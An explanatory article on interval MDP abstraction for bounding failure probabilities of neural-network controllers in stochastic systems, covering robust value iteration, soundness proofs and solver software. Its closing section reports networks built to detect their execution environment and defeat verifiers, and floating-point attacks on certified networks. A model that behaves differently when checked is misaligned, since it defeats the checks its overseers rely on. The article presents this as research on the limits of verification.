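# Interval MDP abstraction of neural policies and neural-controlled stochastic systems

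## Neural policies in random environments and the safety question

Interval MDP abstraction bounds the probability that a system controlled by a neural network fails. It applies to systems that have continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and that change partly at random. The method groups the infinitely many states into finitely many regions and gives a range, or interval, for the probability of moving from one region to another. From this finite model, it computes a bound on the probability of failure that holds for every start state. MDP stands for Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step change under chance and choice.

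Most of these networks are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. Such a network can pass nearly every test and still fail under rare conditions. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note that the network's actions determine which states it encounters later, so errors can build up over a long run even when each individual decision is robust.

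### The closed-loop system

A discrete-time system changes its state at fixed time steps. The state x is a list of real numbers, and the next state is

x′ = f(x, u, w),

where u is the action and w a random disturbance. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a cruise control problem that makes a convenient example. One car follows another, which drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the cars, the follower can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second squared, and a state is unsafe once the follower has overtaken the leader's position. The start states are all those with a gap of 3 to 10 metres and a follower's speed of 26 to 32 metres per second.

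The policy is the trained network's rule for choosing actions from states. The network is usually a ReLU network, in which each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and replaces every negative entry with zero. The last layer skips the replacement and outputs one number per action, called a logit. A deterministic policy can take the action with the highest logit. A random policy converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action a the probability exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ exp(ℓ(b)), where ℓ(a) is the logit of a and the sum runs over all actions b. If the only actions are braking, with logit 2, and accelerating, with logit 1, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27.

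With the policy fixed, nobody has anything left to choose. Each state determines a probability distribution over next states, and the path by which the system reached that state makes no difference. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov process, and environment and policy taken together in this way form the closed-loop system. If the environment itself is deterministic and only the policy is random, the probability P(x, x′) of moving from x to x′ is the sum of the probabilities of all actions that lead from x to x′. (Two different actions may have the same result, hence the sum.)

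### Three sources of chance

Chance can enter through the policy, as in the softmax example. Bacci and Parker mention that random policies help an agent explore during training, cope with states it can only partly observe, and balance several objectives. When chance enters this way in the cruise control problem, every state has at most two successors, one for each action.

Randomness can also enter through the actuator, the hardware that carries out the action. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), adds a fault model to a deterministic policy. For each action, the fault model lists the sequences of actions that may actually result, with their probabilities. An action may fail to execute with probability p, leaving the state unchanged, or it may be "sticky" and execute twice within one time step with probability p. Each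 state again has only finitely many successors.

Continuous noise in the dynamics has to be analyzed through sets of next states, because infinitely many next states are possible and each one has probability zero. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that moves according to x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices, the network computes u from sensor measurements, and w follows a Gaussian distribution. For a set D, one calculates the probability that w takes a value that puts x′ in D. The three sources can occur together, but they require different calculations, and most papers treat one at a time.

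The network is the controller in all three cases, whereas a related line of work uses a network to model the dynamics. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) replace f with a network, add noise, and then look for a controller. The two settings are easy to confuse because both involve building an interval MDP and bounding what a network does over a region. But the guarantee in the 2022 paper is about the learned model, and it carries over to a physical system only to the extent that the network describes that system correctly.

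### What one would like to know

The basic safety question has a horizon of k time steps and a set of start states. What is the highest probability, over all those start states, of entering an unsafe state within k steps? For one start state x, write V(k, x) for this failure probability. When each state has finitely many successors, a backward recursion gives it:

- V(j, x) = 1 if x is unsafe;
- V(0, x) = 0 if x is not unsafe;
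- V(j, x) = Σ P(x, x′) · V(j − 1, x′) otherwise, with the sum over all successors x′.

Suppose that in some state the follower brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1. If it brakes, no collision can occur in the next step. If it accelerates, then with probability 0.2 it accelerates again and collides. The failure probability over two steps is therefore 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02. With continuous noise, an integral replaces the sum, and the recursion is otherwise the same.

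A car can avoid most collisions by never moving, so safety alone is often too weak a requirement. The reach-avoid problem is to find the probability of reaching a goal within k steps without first entering an unsafe state. The recursion changes only in its boundary values, which are 1 for a goal state and 0 for an unsafe state or for any other state when no steps remain. For this problem, the worst start state is the one with the lowest probability.

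For a single start state and finitely many successors, the recursion is a finite calculation. Two actions over 7 steps give at most 128 paths, and over 20 steps about a million. But the cruise control problem has infinitely many start states, each with its own set of possible paths, and the result for one state cannot safely be inferred from a neighbouring state because the policy may act differently there. With continuous noise, even a single start state cannot be handled by enumerating paths, because V(k, x) depends on V(k − 1, x′) at uncountably many states x′. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) note in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that exact computation is generally intractable even for simple linear systems.

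One can estimate the probability of failure by simulating the closed-loop system many times and counting failures. Each run is a yes-or-no trial, so standard statistics gives a confidence interval around the observed frequency, as *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) explains. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for neural policies, deep statistical model checking, which treats the network as a black box and needs only an executable model of the problem. This may be enough for a single start state, because a thousand runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.003 with 95% confidence.

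However, the result does not extend to all start states. If the starts are random, the estimate describes the average start and gives little information about the worst. If one start in ten thousand leads to certain failure, a thousand random starts will miss every such state about nine times out of ten. More samples improve the odds, but no number of them can bound the failure probability at unsampled states without further knowledge of how that probability varies between samples.

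Most of this work uses a finite horizon k. For Gaussian noise, the reason is that a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so from every state in a bounded safe set the system has at least some fixed chance ε > 0 of leaving in the next step. Its chance of still being inside after k steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) also observes that the system eventually leaves with probability 1.

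In an example from Laurenti and Lahijanian, a point on a line moves at each step by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.1, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. For starting points between −0.25 and 0.25, they certify a probability of at least 0.8275 of staying safe for ten steps. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability of staying safe is 0, and a point that starts in the middle leaves after somewhat more than a hundred steps on average. Asking whether the system ever fails would give the same uninformative answer for every policy. Systems with finitely many successors can be safe forever, since all the successors may lie inside the safe set. The reason to limit their horizon is more computational, because Bacci and Parker unfold the finite model step by step, which makes it larger.

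### From infinitely many states to a finite model

An ordinary Markov decision process has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite list of choices. Each choice comes with one exact probability distribution over next states. In verification the states of the MDP are regions, sets of continuous states that the finite model treats as one. The choices have nothing to do with the actions of the policy, which is already fixed. They represent what the region leaves open, namely where inside it the system actually is. An imagined adversary makes the choice so as to produce the highest failure probability, and the recursion above gains a maximum:

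V(j, r) = max over choices c of Σ P(r, c, r′) · V(j − 1, r′),

where r is a region that contains no unsafe state and r′ runs over the possible next regions. A region with even one unsafe state in it counts as unsafe.

This is enough for faulty actuators. Suppose the policy brakes in one part of a region and accelerates in the rest. One can split the region into those two parts and let the adversary choose between them. The policy takes the same action throughout each part, and the probability of a fault depends only on the action. Every state in a part therefore has exactly the same probabilities, so finitely many distributions cover the infinitely many states in the region.

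This arrangement no longer works when the policy is random. The network may brake with probability 0.70 at one corner of a region, 0.80 at another, and every value in between at the points between them, so no finite list of exact distributions covers them all. Continuous noise causes the same problem, because even a small change in the starting point changes the probability of landing in a given next region.

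Control theorists had an older way around the problem, which was to pick one representative point in each region, compute exact probabilities from that point, and bound the resulting error separately. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which the error is at most the product of the horizon, the diameter of the largest region, the volume of the state space, and a constant for how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. The bound is correct but can be very loose. For the point on a line described above, that constant is about 24, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 over ten steps would take about 97,000 regions, even though the problem has only one dimension. The formula also assumes a smooth density, which a random policy with two or three successors per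 state does not have.

An interval MDP includes the variation in the model. The probability of braking is given as the interval [0.70, 0.80], and the adversary chooses the exact value. For a random policy in the cruise control problem, the whole method works as follows.

1. Divide the states into regions, for instance all those with a gap of 5 to 6 metres and a follower's speed of 29 to 30 metres per second.
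2. Bound the output of the network over each region, so that the probability of each action has a lower and an upper limit there.
3. For each action, find a region that contains every state the system can reach from the present one, and attach the interval for that action to the transition.
4. Work backward from the horizon, with the adversary taking the worst probabilities that the intervals permit.

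The result is an upper bound on the probability of failure from any state in the starting region, provided the model of the environment is right. If the bound is too high to be useful, one splits the regions and repeats the analysis.

### Two research traditions

The finite model comes from control theory, specifically the study of stochastic hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities, discrete modes and chance. Lavaei and colleagues trace the first finite abstractions of such systems to work published in 2010. The main obstacle, clear early on, is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) describes the later move to interval MDPs as a response to the loose error bounds of the ordinary MDP approach.

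The bounds on the network come from neural network verification, a separate field that developed largely around image classifiers. Its tools take a set of inputs and either search for one that produces a forbidden output or compute bounds on all the outputs. The exact problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, meaning that no known method avoids exponential effort in the worst case, so many tools compute bounds that are correct but wider than necessary. These tools have become fast. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe one that handles tens of thousands of input sets at once on a graphics processor and can bound the policy and the dynamics together as one function. But when applied to policies, such tools have mostly been used to check one decision at a time, such as whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could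 ever choose to go forward. Of the methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate, all but three check a single step.

Researchers brought the two fields together between about 2020 and 2022. In 2020, Bacci and Parker combined network analysis with an ordinary MDP for policies with faulty actuators. A year later, Sun and colleagues analyzed a ReLU controller under Gaussian noise, using upper bounds on the transition probabilities between regions. In 2022, Bacci and Parker used interval MDPs for random policies. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier interval method for stochastic systems with general nonlinear controllers, but report that it needs very fine partitions to give accurate bounds. The newer work added a region-by-region analysis of the network itself.

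## Interval Markov decision processes and how they are solved

An interval MDP has a finite set of regions and, in each region r, a finite list of choices. For every choice c and every next region r′, it contains a lower bound L(r, c, r′) and an upper bound U(r, c, r′) on the probability of moving to r′. The ambiguity set Γ(r, c) consists of all probability distributions p over next regions that satisfy two conditions:

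- L(r, c, r′) ≤ p(r′) ≤ U(r, c, r′) for every r′;
- Σ p(r′) = 1, with the sum over all r′.

Such a distribution exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the lower bounds sum to at most 1, and the upper bounds sum to at least 1. Under these conditions, if all the probabilities rise continuously from their lower bounds to their upper bounds, their sum also rises continuously from at most 1 to at least 1, so it must equal 1 at some point.

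Suppose a region has one choice and three successors A, B and C, with the probability intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.6]. The lower bounds add up to 0.6 and the upper bounds to 1.5, so the ambiguity set is not empty. The three probabilities depend on one another because they must add up to 1. If A and C both have probability 0.3, then B must have probability 0.4, although its interval is wider.

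An interval MDP is an ordinary MDP if every lower bound equals its upper bound, since each ambiguity set then contains one distribution. If every region has only one choice, the model is an interval Markov chain, in which only the probabilities are uncertain. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) defines a more general model, the uncertain MDP, whose ambiguity sets may be any sets of distributions. Such a set could, for instance, impose a lower bound on the combined probability of several regions, which separate intervals cannot always express. Set-valued MDPs, which assign exact probabilities to sets of next regions, are also uncertain MDPs.

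### Who makes the choices

When we verify a trained network, the choices represent only where in the region the state lies. Bacci and Parker divide each region into parts, compute separate intervals for each part, and let choice j mean that the state is in part j. They number the choices rather than call them "actions" to avoid confusion with the policy's actions.

In controller design, as in the work of Adams and colleagues, the choices are control actions. The designer makes them, and the adversary controls only the probabilities. The mathematics is nearly the same when the adversary also makes the choices, but the difference matters a great deal.

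The choices and the probabilities can each be set to maximize or minimize the result, which gives four extreme values. For example, a region might have two parts, where the probability of entering a target set in the next step lies in [0.1, 0.2] from the first part and in [0.3, 0.5] from the second.

| Choices | Probabilities | Value here | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | max | 0.5 | Upper bound for a fixed policy, usually on failure |
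| max | min | 0.3 | Probability of success that a designer can guarantee |
| min | min | 0.1 | Lower bound for a fixed policy, usually on success |
| min | max | 0.2 | Lowest bound on failure that a designer can guarantee |

For a fixed policy, the max-max value is an upper bound on the probability of failure, but Bacci and Parker point out that the max-min value need not be a lower bound. A state in the first part may have a failure probability of 0.15, which is below the max-min value of 0.3, because the maximum over choices places the state in the more dangerous part. They suggest using the max-min value only as a guide to refinement. The min-min value does give a lower bound, provided that a region counts as unsafe only if every state in it is unsafe.

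### Fixed once, or chosen afresh

Probability intervals entered computer science as a way to write specifications. In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) label each transition with a set of allowed probabilities, and under one of their criteria, a specification describes a set of processes. In artificial intelligence, Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, put upper and lower bounds on both the transition probabilities and the rewards of an MDP. They intended the bounds for problems with unknown parameters and for models that group many states into one. Verification now uses intervals for the second purpose.

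Neither idea settles how long a probability stays the same. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2006), in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the Presence of Uncertainties*, separate two readings of an interval Markov chain:

- In an uncertain Markov chain, someone picks all the probabilities at the start, and they never change. This is the reading that Sen and colleagues attribute to Jonsson and Larsen.
- In an interval MDP, an adversary picks a new distribution from the ambiguity set before every transition.

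(Sen and colleagues thus use "interval MDP" even for a model with one choice per region. The adversary's selection of a distribution plays the part of the choice.)

The two readings can give different failure probabilities. Suppose that from region R the system stays in R with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to region D or region E. The transition probabilities to D and E each lie in [0, 0.5]. From D the system fails in the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays safe permanently. From E it always fails, but only after two steps. The horizon is three steps.

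If the probabilities are fixed once, the worst case sends everything that leaves R to E. The system then fails within three steps if it leaves R in the first step, which has probability 0.5. An adversary who can choose again at each step can raise the failure probability to 0.625. The adversary picks E on the first visit to R. If the system is still in R one step later, the adversary switches to D, because going to E would no longer cause failure within three steps. This switch adds 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.125.

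Abstraction requires the second reading, because the system may return to a region at a different point, where the network gives the actions different probabilities. In the example, the first visit might be at a point from which the system tends towards E and the second at a point from which it tends towards D, so a bound of 0.5 would be false. The adversary has more freedom than the real system, which cannot jump to whichever point is worst, so the upper bound is still valid but higher than necessary.

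The two readings give the same optimal probability of ever reaching a target when there is no time limit. Haddad and Monmege (2016) note in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that some optimal strategy then uses the same distribution on every visit, so being free to change it does not improve the result. The readings can differ for more complicated properties. Sen and colleagues give an interval chain and a formula with two probability conditions that holds for the chain under the first reading but fails under the second. The first reading is also harder to compute with. In their analysis, it leads to equations in which unknown probabilities multiply each other, and the problem is NP-hard.

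### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration is the backward recursion for an ordinary MDP with a second maximum, taken over the distributions in the ambiguity set. The boundary values stay the same, and in all other cases the highest failure probability over j steps from region r is

V(j, r) = max over c, max over p in Γ(r, c), of Σ p(r′) · V(j − 1, r′).

For the other three extreme values, one replaces one or both maxima by minima.

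The recursion can treat each region and step separately because the adversary's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere. This property is called rectangularity. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, developed the general theory of such robust recursions in 2005, for ambiguity sets of many shapes. If the same unknown quantity governed several regions, the separate maxima might require different values of it, and the result would then be an upper bound that no single value could produce.

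The inner maximum is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. A general solver could handle it, but intervals allow a much simpler method:

1. Sort the next regions by their values V(j − 1, r′), highest first.
2. Give every next region its lower bound.
3. Compute how much probability is left, which is 1 minus the sum of the lower bounds.
4. Go down the list and raise each region to its upper bound until nothing is left. The last region to receive anything may get only part of its range.

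Suppose A, B and C in the earlier example have the values 1, 0.4 and 0. Their lower bounds are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so 0.4 is left to distribute. A has the highest value and takes 0.2, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.3. B takes the remaining 0.2 and rises to 0.4, and C stays at 0.3. The maximum is therefore

0.3 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.46.

For the minimum, the remaining probability is assigned from the other end of the list. C gets 0.3 and reaches 0.6, B gets the last 0.1 and reaches 0.3, and A stays at 0.1. The result is 0.1 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.4 + 0.6 · 0 = 0.22. Multiplying each value by its upper probability bound would give 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54, a correct but looser upper bound, because those probabilities sum to 1.5.

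No other allowed distribution gives a larger sum than the one the ordering algorithm produces. Moving probability ε from one region to another changes the sum by ε times the difference between their values, so increasing the sum requires moving probability to a region with a higher value. But every region above the stopping point already has its maximum probability, and every region below it has its minimum.

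One can check the example by hand, because the ambiguity set is a flat shape with straight edges. A linear function reaches its extremes at corners, and at a corner all the probabilities except at most one are at an end of their intervals. Here there are five corners:

| p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
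| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.22 |

An interval MDP is therefore equivalent to an ordinary MDP with one choice for each corner. This equivalence is useful in proofs but impractical for computation, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors. For example, 21 successors that each have the interval [1/42, 3/42] give about 3.9 million corners. The ordering algorithm finds the best corner without listing them all.

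According to Haddad and Monmege, the inner step for one choice in a model with n regions takes time on the order of n log n, most of it for sorting. The order depends only on the values from the previous iteration, so each iteration needs just one sort for all regions and choices, followed by a pass over the stored intervals. Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, point out that the number of intervals can grow with the square of the number of regions, multiplied by the number of choices. Ten thousand regions with one choice each could need 100 million intervals, or about 1.6 gigabytes in double precision. Models reach this size under Gaussian noise, which can carry the system from any region to any other. A random policy with two actions produces far smaller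 models, since each choice has at most two successors.

### When the horizon has no limit

With a horizon of k steps, the algorithm runs k iterations and stops. With an unbounded horizon, the values increase towards the true probability but may never reach it exactly, so the algorithm usually stops when an iteration changes no value by more than some small threshold.

Value iteration can return a result far from the true value if it stops as soon as the values change only slightly. Haddad and Monmege built a chain of 21 states in which the probability of reaching the target from the middle state is exactly 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, the model checker PRISM stopped after 10 iterations and returned 0.000977. With a stopping rule based on relative change, it stopped after 780 iterations and returned 0.198. In both cases the values were still rising slowly. This kind of error is dangerous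 when computing a failure probability, because the result is too low.

Their solution is interval iteration, which adds a second sequence of values that starts at 1 instead of 0 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the algorithm stops when they are close together. On the same chain, this took 10,548 iterations and returned the range 0.4995 to 0.5005.

The upper sequence can get stuck above the true probability of reaching the target. If some choice lets the system stay in a region forever, the update can keep that region's value at 1 even if the true probability is much lower. Before iterating, the solver must therefore find all groups of regions in which the system can remain forever and merge each group into a single state. In an interval MDP, these groups can depend on the probabilities as well as on the choices. For example, if the probability of leaving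 a group lies in [0, 0.5], the adversary can set it to 0 and keep the system inside. Haddad and Monmege find these groups in polynomial time, again without listing the corners.

In *IMPaCT*, Wooding and Lavaei (2024) regard unbounded horizons as a main reason to use interval MDPs. Their bounds remain valid for any horizon, whereas the error bound of the representative-point method grows with the number of steps. Interval MDP bounds can still be uninformative, as they are for a bounded safe set under Gaussian noise. Unbounded horizons make more sense for reach-avoid problems, where a run can end by reaching the target.

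### Goals that require memory

Some requirements depend on more than the current region. For example, a robot may have to collect a parcel and then deliver it without entering an unsafe area. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Standard algorithms translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the labels of the regions along a run, such as "parcel" or "unsafe", and tracks progress. The robot's automaton needs four states: still looking, carrying, delivered, and failed.

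The product of the interval MDP and the automaton has a state for each pair of a region and an automaton state. Its transition intervals are those of the original model, and the automaton state changes according to the label. A thousand regions and four automaton states give at most 4,000 pairs. The goal is to reach a pair marked "delivered", and robust value iteration applies as before. The regions must follow the borders of the labelled areas so that all states in a region have the same label.

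Requirements about infinite runs take more work. A robot might have to keep returning to its charging station forever, so no finite part of a run can show that it succeeds. For an ordinary MDP, one finds the groups of pairs in which the system can stay forever while meeting the requirement, and computes the probability of reaching such a group.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that this carries over to stable interval MDPs, in which every transition either has a positive lower bound or is impossible. The adversary can change the probabilities in a stable model but cannot remove a transition, so the groups are the same as in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable model, some possible transitions have a lower bound of zero, so the adversary can remove them and the problem becomes a two-player game. The paper gives a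 small example in which one choice succeeds with probability at least 2/3, although the best chance of reaching a region of certain success is only 1/3. The adversary can keep the system away from that region forever, but staying away forever also counts as success.

The distinction also affects which automata one can use. Compact automata are often nondeterministic, meaning they may allow several next states after the same label, and one must be chosen. Making them deterministic can enlarge them exponentially. For stable models, Bahmani and colleagues prove that a class of nondeterministic automata already used for ordinary MDPs gives correct results. Unstable models require automata whose next states can be chosen correctly from the past alone, even against an adversary.

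The random policies of Bacci and Parker are the easier case, because their definition of an interval MDP requires each transition to have either a positive lower bound or a probability of exactly zero. Models of continuous noise often have lower bounds of zero. In a worked example by Gracia and Lahijanian, all the lower bounds on transitions out of one region are zero.

Bahmani and colleagues tested their algorithms on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 14.9 million transitions. One algorithm is a form of interval iteration that multiplies the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 so that they cannot get stuck. The other fixes the adversary's distributions, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, uses the ordering algorithm to find worse distributions, and repeats until nothing changes. It returns the exact value in exact arithmetic. On a model with 1,600 states, it settled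 after about five rounds, though each round takes more computation, and the total running times of the two algorithms were similar.

### Software

Bacci and Parker solve their interval MDPs with an extension of PRISM, a general model checker for probabilistic systems. Wooding and Lavaei describe PRISM's support for interval MDPs as a recent addition, and object that users must list every state and transition explicitly. This is less of a burden when another program has already computed the regions and intervals than when someone writes the model by hand. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti also list Storm, another general model checker, among the tools that can run value iteration on interval MDPs.

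*IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) is a package for the Julia programming language that focuses on solving interval MDPs. It computes all four combinations of maximum and minimum, both for the probability of reaching a set and for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. It reads PRISM's files and can run on a graphics processor, where it does both the sorting and the distribution of probability in parallel. The developers compared it with PRISM and an older program, bmdp-tool, on 35 models with a horizon of 200 steps. On the largest model, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds, PRISM took 1,235, and IntervalMDP.jl took 372 on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics processor.

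IMPaCT covers more of the process. It starts from the equations of a system with noise, divides the states into regions, computes the intervals, and solves the model for safety, reachability or reach-avoid problems. Wooding and Lavaei built it around interval iteration, which guarantees convergence for unbounded horizons. IntervalMDP.jl, as its developers described it in 2024, instead stops an unbounded computation when the change between iterations falls below a tolerance set by the user, the kind of rule that failed on the 21-state chain. Work on neural policies typically uses finite horizons, where the number of iterations is known in advance, so both programs avoid this problem.

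## What makes a probability bound sound

A solver can solve an interval MDP perfectly and still return a false bound, because someone may have built the model from intervals or labels that do not fit the real system. An upper bound on the failure probability is sound if the model meets two conditions:

- For every state x in a region r that does not count as unsafe, the true distribution over next regions lies in the ambiguity set of some choice in r.
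- A region counts as unsafe if any of its states is unsafe.

The true distribution over next regions comes from assigning each possible outcome of the step to a region that contains the resulting state, then adding up the probabilities for each region. This assignment is unique unless regions overlap, as they can in the models of Bacci and Parker, in which case one suitable assignment is enough.

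Gracia and Lahijanian state the transition condition for controller design, where the choices are control actions. For every action, the true distribution has to lie in that action's ambiguity set, since the designer may pick any of them. With a fixed policy, the true distribution at x only has to lie in the ambiguity set of the choice that represents the part containing x.

Suppose the network brakes with probability 0.75 at some state. The interval [0.70, 0.80] covers this state, but if a faulty calculation produced [0.70, 0.74] instead, the model would omit the state's true distribution and no later step would reveal the mistake. By contrast, widening an interval, adding a choice or labelling one more region as unsafe can raise the bound but cannot make a sound bound false.

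### The proof

Let V(j, x) be the true probability that the system fails within j steps from state x, and let V(j, r) be the max-max value of region r. If both conditions hold, then V(j, x) ≤ V(j, r) for every j, every region r and every state x in r. The proof is by induction on j.

With no steps left, V(0, x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If x is unsafe, its region r also counts as unsafe, so V(0, r) is 1. Otherwise, V(0, x) is 0, which cannot exceed V(0, r).

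Now suppose the claim holds for j − 1 steps. If r counts as unsafe, V(j, r) is 1 and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise x is not unsafe either. Let qᵢ be the probability of outcome i, xᵢ the state it leads to, and rᵢ the region assigned to it. Then:

1. V(j, x) = Σ qᵢ · V(j − 1, xᵢ), by the recursion for the true failure probability.
2. This is at most Σ qᵢ · V(j − 1, rᵢ), because xᵢ lies in rᵢ and the claim holds for j − 1 steps.
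3. Adding up the outcomes that share a region turns this sum into Σ p(r′) · V(j − 1, r′), where p is the true distribution over next regions.
4. The adversary is allowed to pick p, so the maximum over all choices and distributions, which is V(j, r), is at least as large.

For example, let the next region have the value 0.02 after braking and 0.20 after accelerating. A state that brakes with probability 0.75 has a failure probability of at most 0.75 · 0.02 + 0.25 · 0.20 = 0.065. The adversary can lower the probability of braking to 0.70, which raises the bound to 0.074.

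With continuous noise, an integral replaces the sum over outcomes. The argument does not depend on the shape of the ambiguity sets, so it also applies to set-valued MDPs and other uncertain MDPs.

### A gap in the published proof

Bacci and Parker state this result for random policies as Theorem 1 of their 2022 paper. The theorem is correct, but the proof in the appendix does not establish it.

Their idea is to exhibit one adversary strategy that fails at least as often as the real system. In each region, this strategy picks the part that contains the actual state and gives every transition the upper end of its interval. But the upper ends generally add up to more than 1. With [0.70, 0.80] for braking and [0.20, 0.30] for accelerating, they add up to 1.1, so no distribution in the ambiguity set has these probabilities. If both next regions were unsafe, the formula would return a failure "probability"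 of 1.1.

The remaining steps of the proof show that the true failure probability is at most the result of this inflated calculation. The max-max value is also at most that result, so the proof does not establish whether the true probability is at most the max-max value. In the example with regions A, B and C in the previous section, the inflated sum was 0.54 and the correct maximum was 0.46, so the published argument would not rule out a true value of 0.50.

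The argument does work if the upper ends add up to exactly 1. The true probabilities also add up to 1 and none exceeds its upper end, so each must equal its upper end at every state in the part. The probabilities therefore do not vary within the part. This is the case in the 2020 paper on faulty actuators, where Bacci and Parker use an ordinary MDP and a nearly identical proof.

Both proofs also have a smaller gap. The strategy depends on the actual state, while a strategy in the finite model can depend only on the regions visited so far. Braking and accelerating might lead to different parts of the same region. The strategy in the finite model would then have to make two different choices for the same history of regions.

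The value-function proof avoids both problems because it compares values one region at a time, without describing a complete strategy. The remaining step is to check that Bacci and Parker's construction meets the transition condition. For a state in part j, the probability of entering region r′ is the sum of the probabilities of all actions that lead there. The model's interval for r′ runs from the sum of those actions' lower bounds to the sum of their upper bounds, so it contains the true probability, and the true probabilities add up to 1. The gap does not affect the paper's bounds either, because robust value iteration optimizes only over distributions that add up to 1.

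### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound of 0.3 may mean that the policy is dangerous or merely that the regions are too coarse. A lower bound would help tell these cases apart, but it cannot be obtained from the model that gives the upper bound. Bacci and Parker name lower bounds as future work in both papers.

Labelling a whole region unsafe when only part of it is unsafe can make a lower bound on the failure probability unsound. For example, a region in which the gap between the cars runs from −0.1 to 2 metres is labelled unsafe and gets the value 1, although a follower 2 metres behind at the leader's speed has not failed and may never fail. Minimizing over choices and probabilities does not correct this, because the label fixes the region's value beforehand.

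A valid lower bound on the failure probability therefore requires the min-min value described in the previous section, with only entirely unsafe regions labelled unsafe. The proof is the same with the inequalities reversed. The lower-bound model also needs transitions out of partly unsafe regions, which the upper-bound model can omit because it stops there. These transitions have to be valid only for the safe states in the region, since the unsafe ones have a failure probability of 1, and no lower bound can exceed that.

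In a reach-avoid problem, a lower bound on the probability of success should treat a region as part of the goal only if it lies entirely inside the goal, and as unsafe if any of it is unsafe. Gracia and Lahijanian label their regions this way, but they use the same labels for both the lower and upper ends of an interval that is supposed to contain the probability of success.

The lower bound is sound, and the upper bound is too if the borders of the regions exactly follow those of the goal and the unsafe set. Otherwise, the upper bound can be too low. Suppose the goal is the set of points from 0 to 1, and one region runs from 0.9 to 1.1. A system that starts at 0.95 has already reached the goal, so its true probability of success is 1. But the finite model treats the whole region as outside the goal and may well give it an upper bound below 1.

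### Rounding errors in the network

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate a certificate. They studied MIPVerify, which turns a question about a network into a mixed-integer linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). The commercial solver Gurobi then solves the program.

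Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's classification. They then looked for the permitted change that came closest to altering it, and added random disturbances of around 0.0000002 per pixel until the network, when run, classified the image differently. They found such images for several standard implementations of the same network, which have different rounding errors.

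Bacci and Parker also bound the logits of their policies with mixed-integer programs and Gurobi, so their bounds are open to the same kind of error. For a random policy the damage should usually be tiny. If rounding shifts each of two logits by at most a millionth, the probability of an action changes by at most 0.0000005, and the failure probability over 7 steps by at most 0.0000035. A deterministic policy is more exposed, because an equally small shift can reverse the action at states where the two logits are nearly equal. In either case one can widen the bounds on the logits by a small margin, provided one knows how large the rounding errors can be. (A solver that stops before it finds the exact maximum also has to report its proven limit on the maximum. The best value it has found so far may be too low.)

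In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) raise a more fundamental objection. Even if a verifier handles its own rounding correctly, it bounds an ideal network computed in exact real numbers, not the one that runs on the machine. Floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behavior in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

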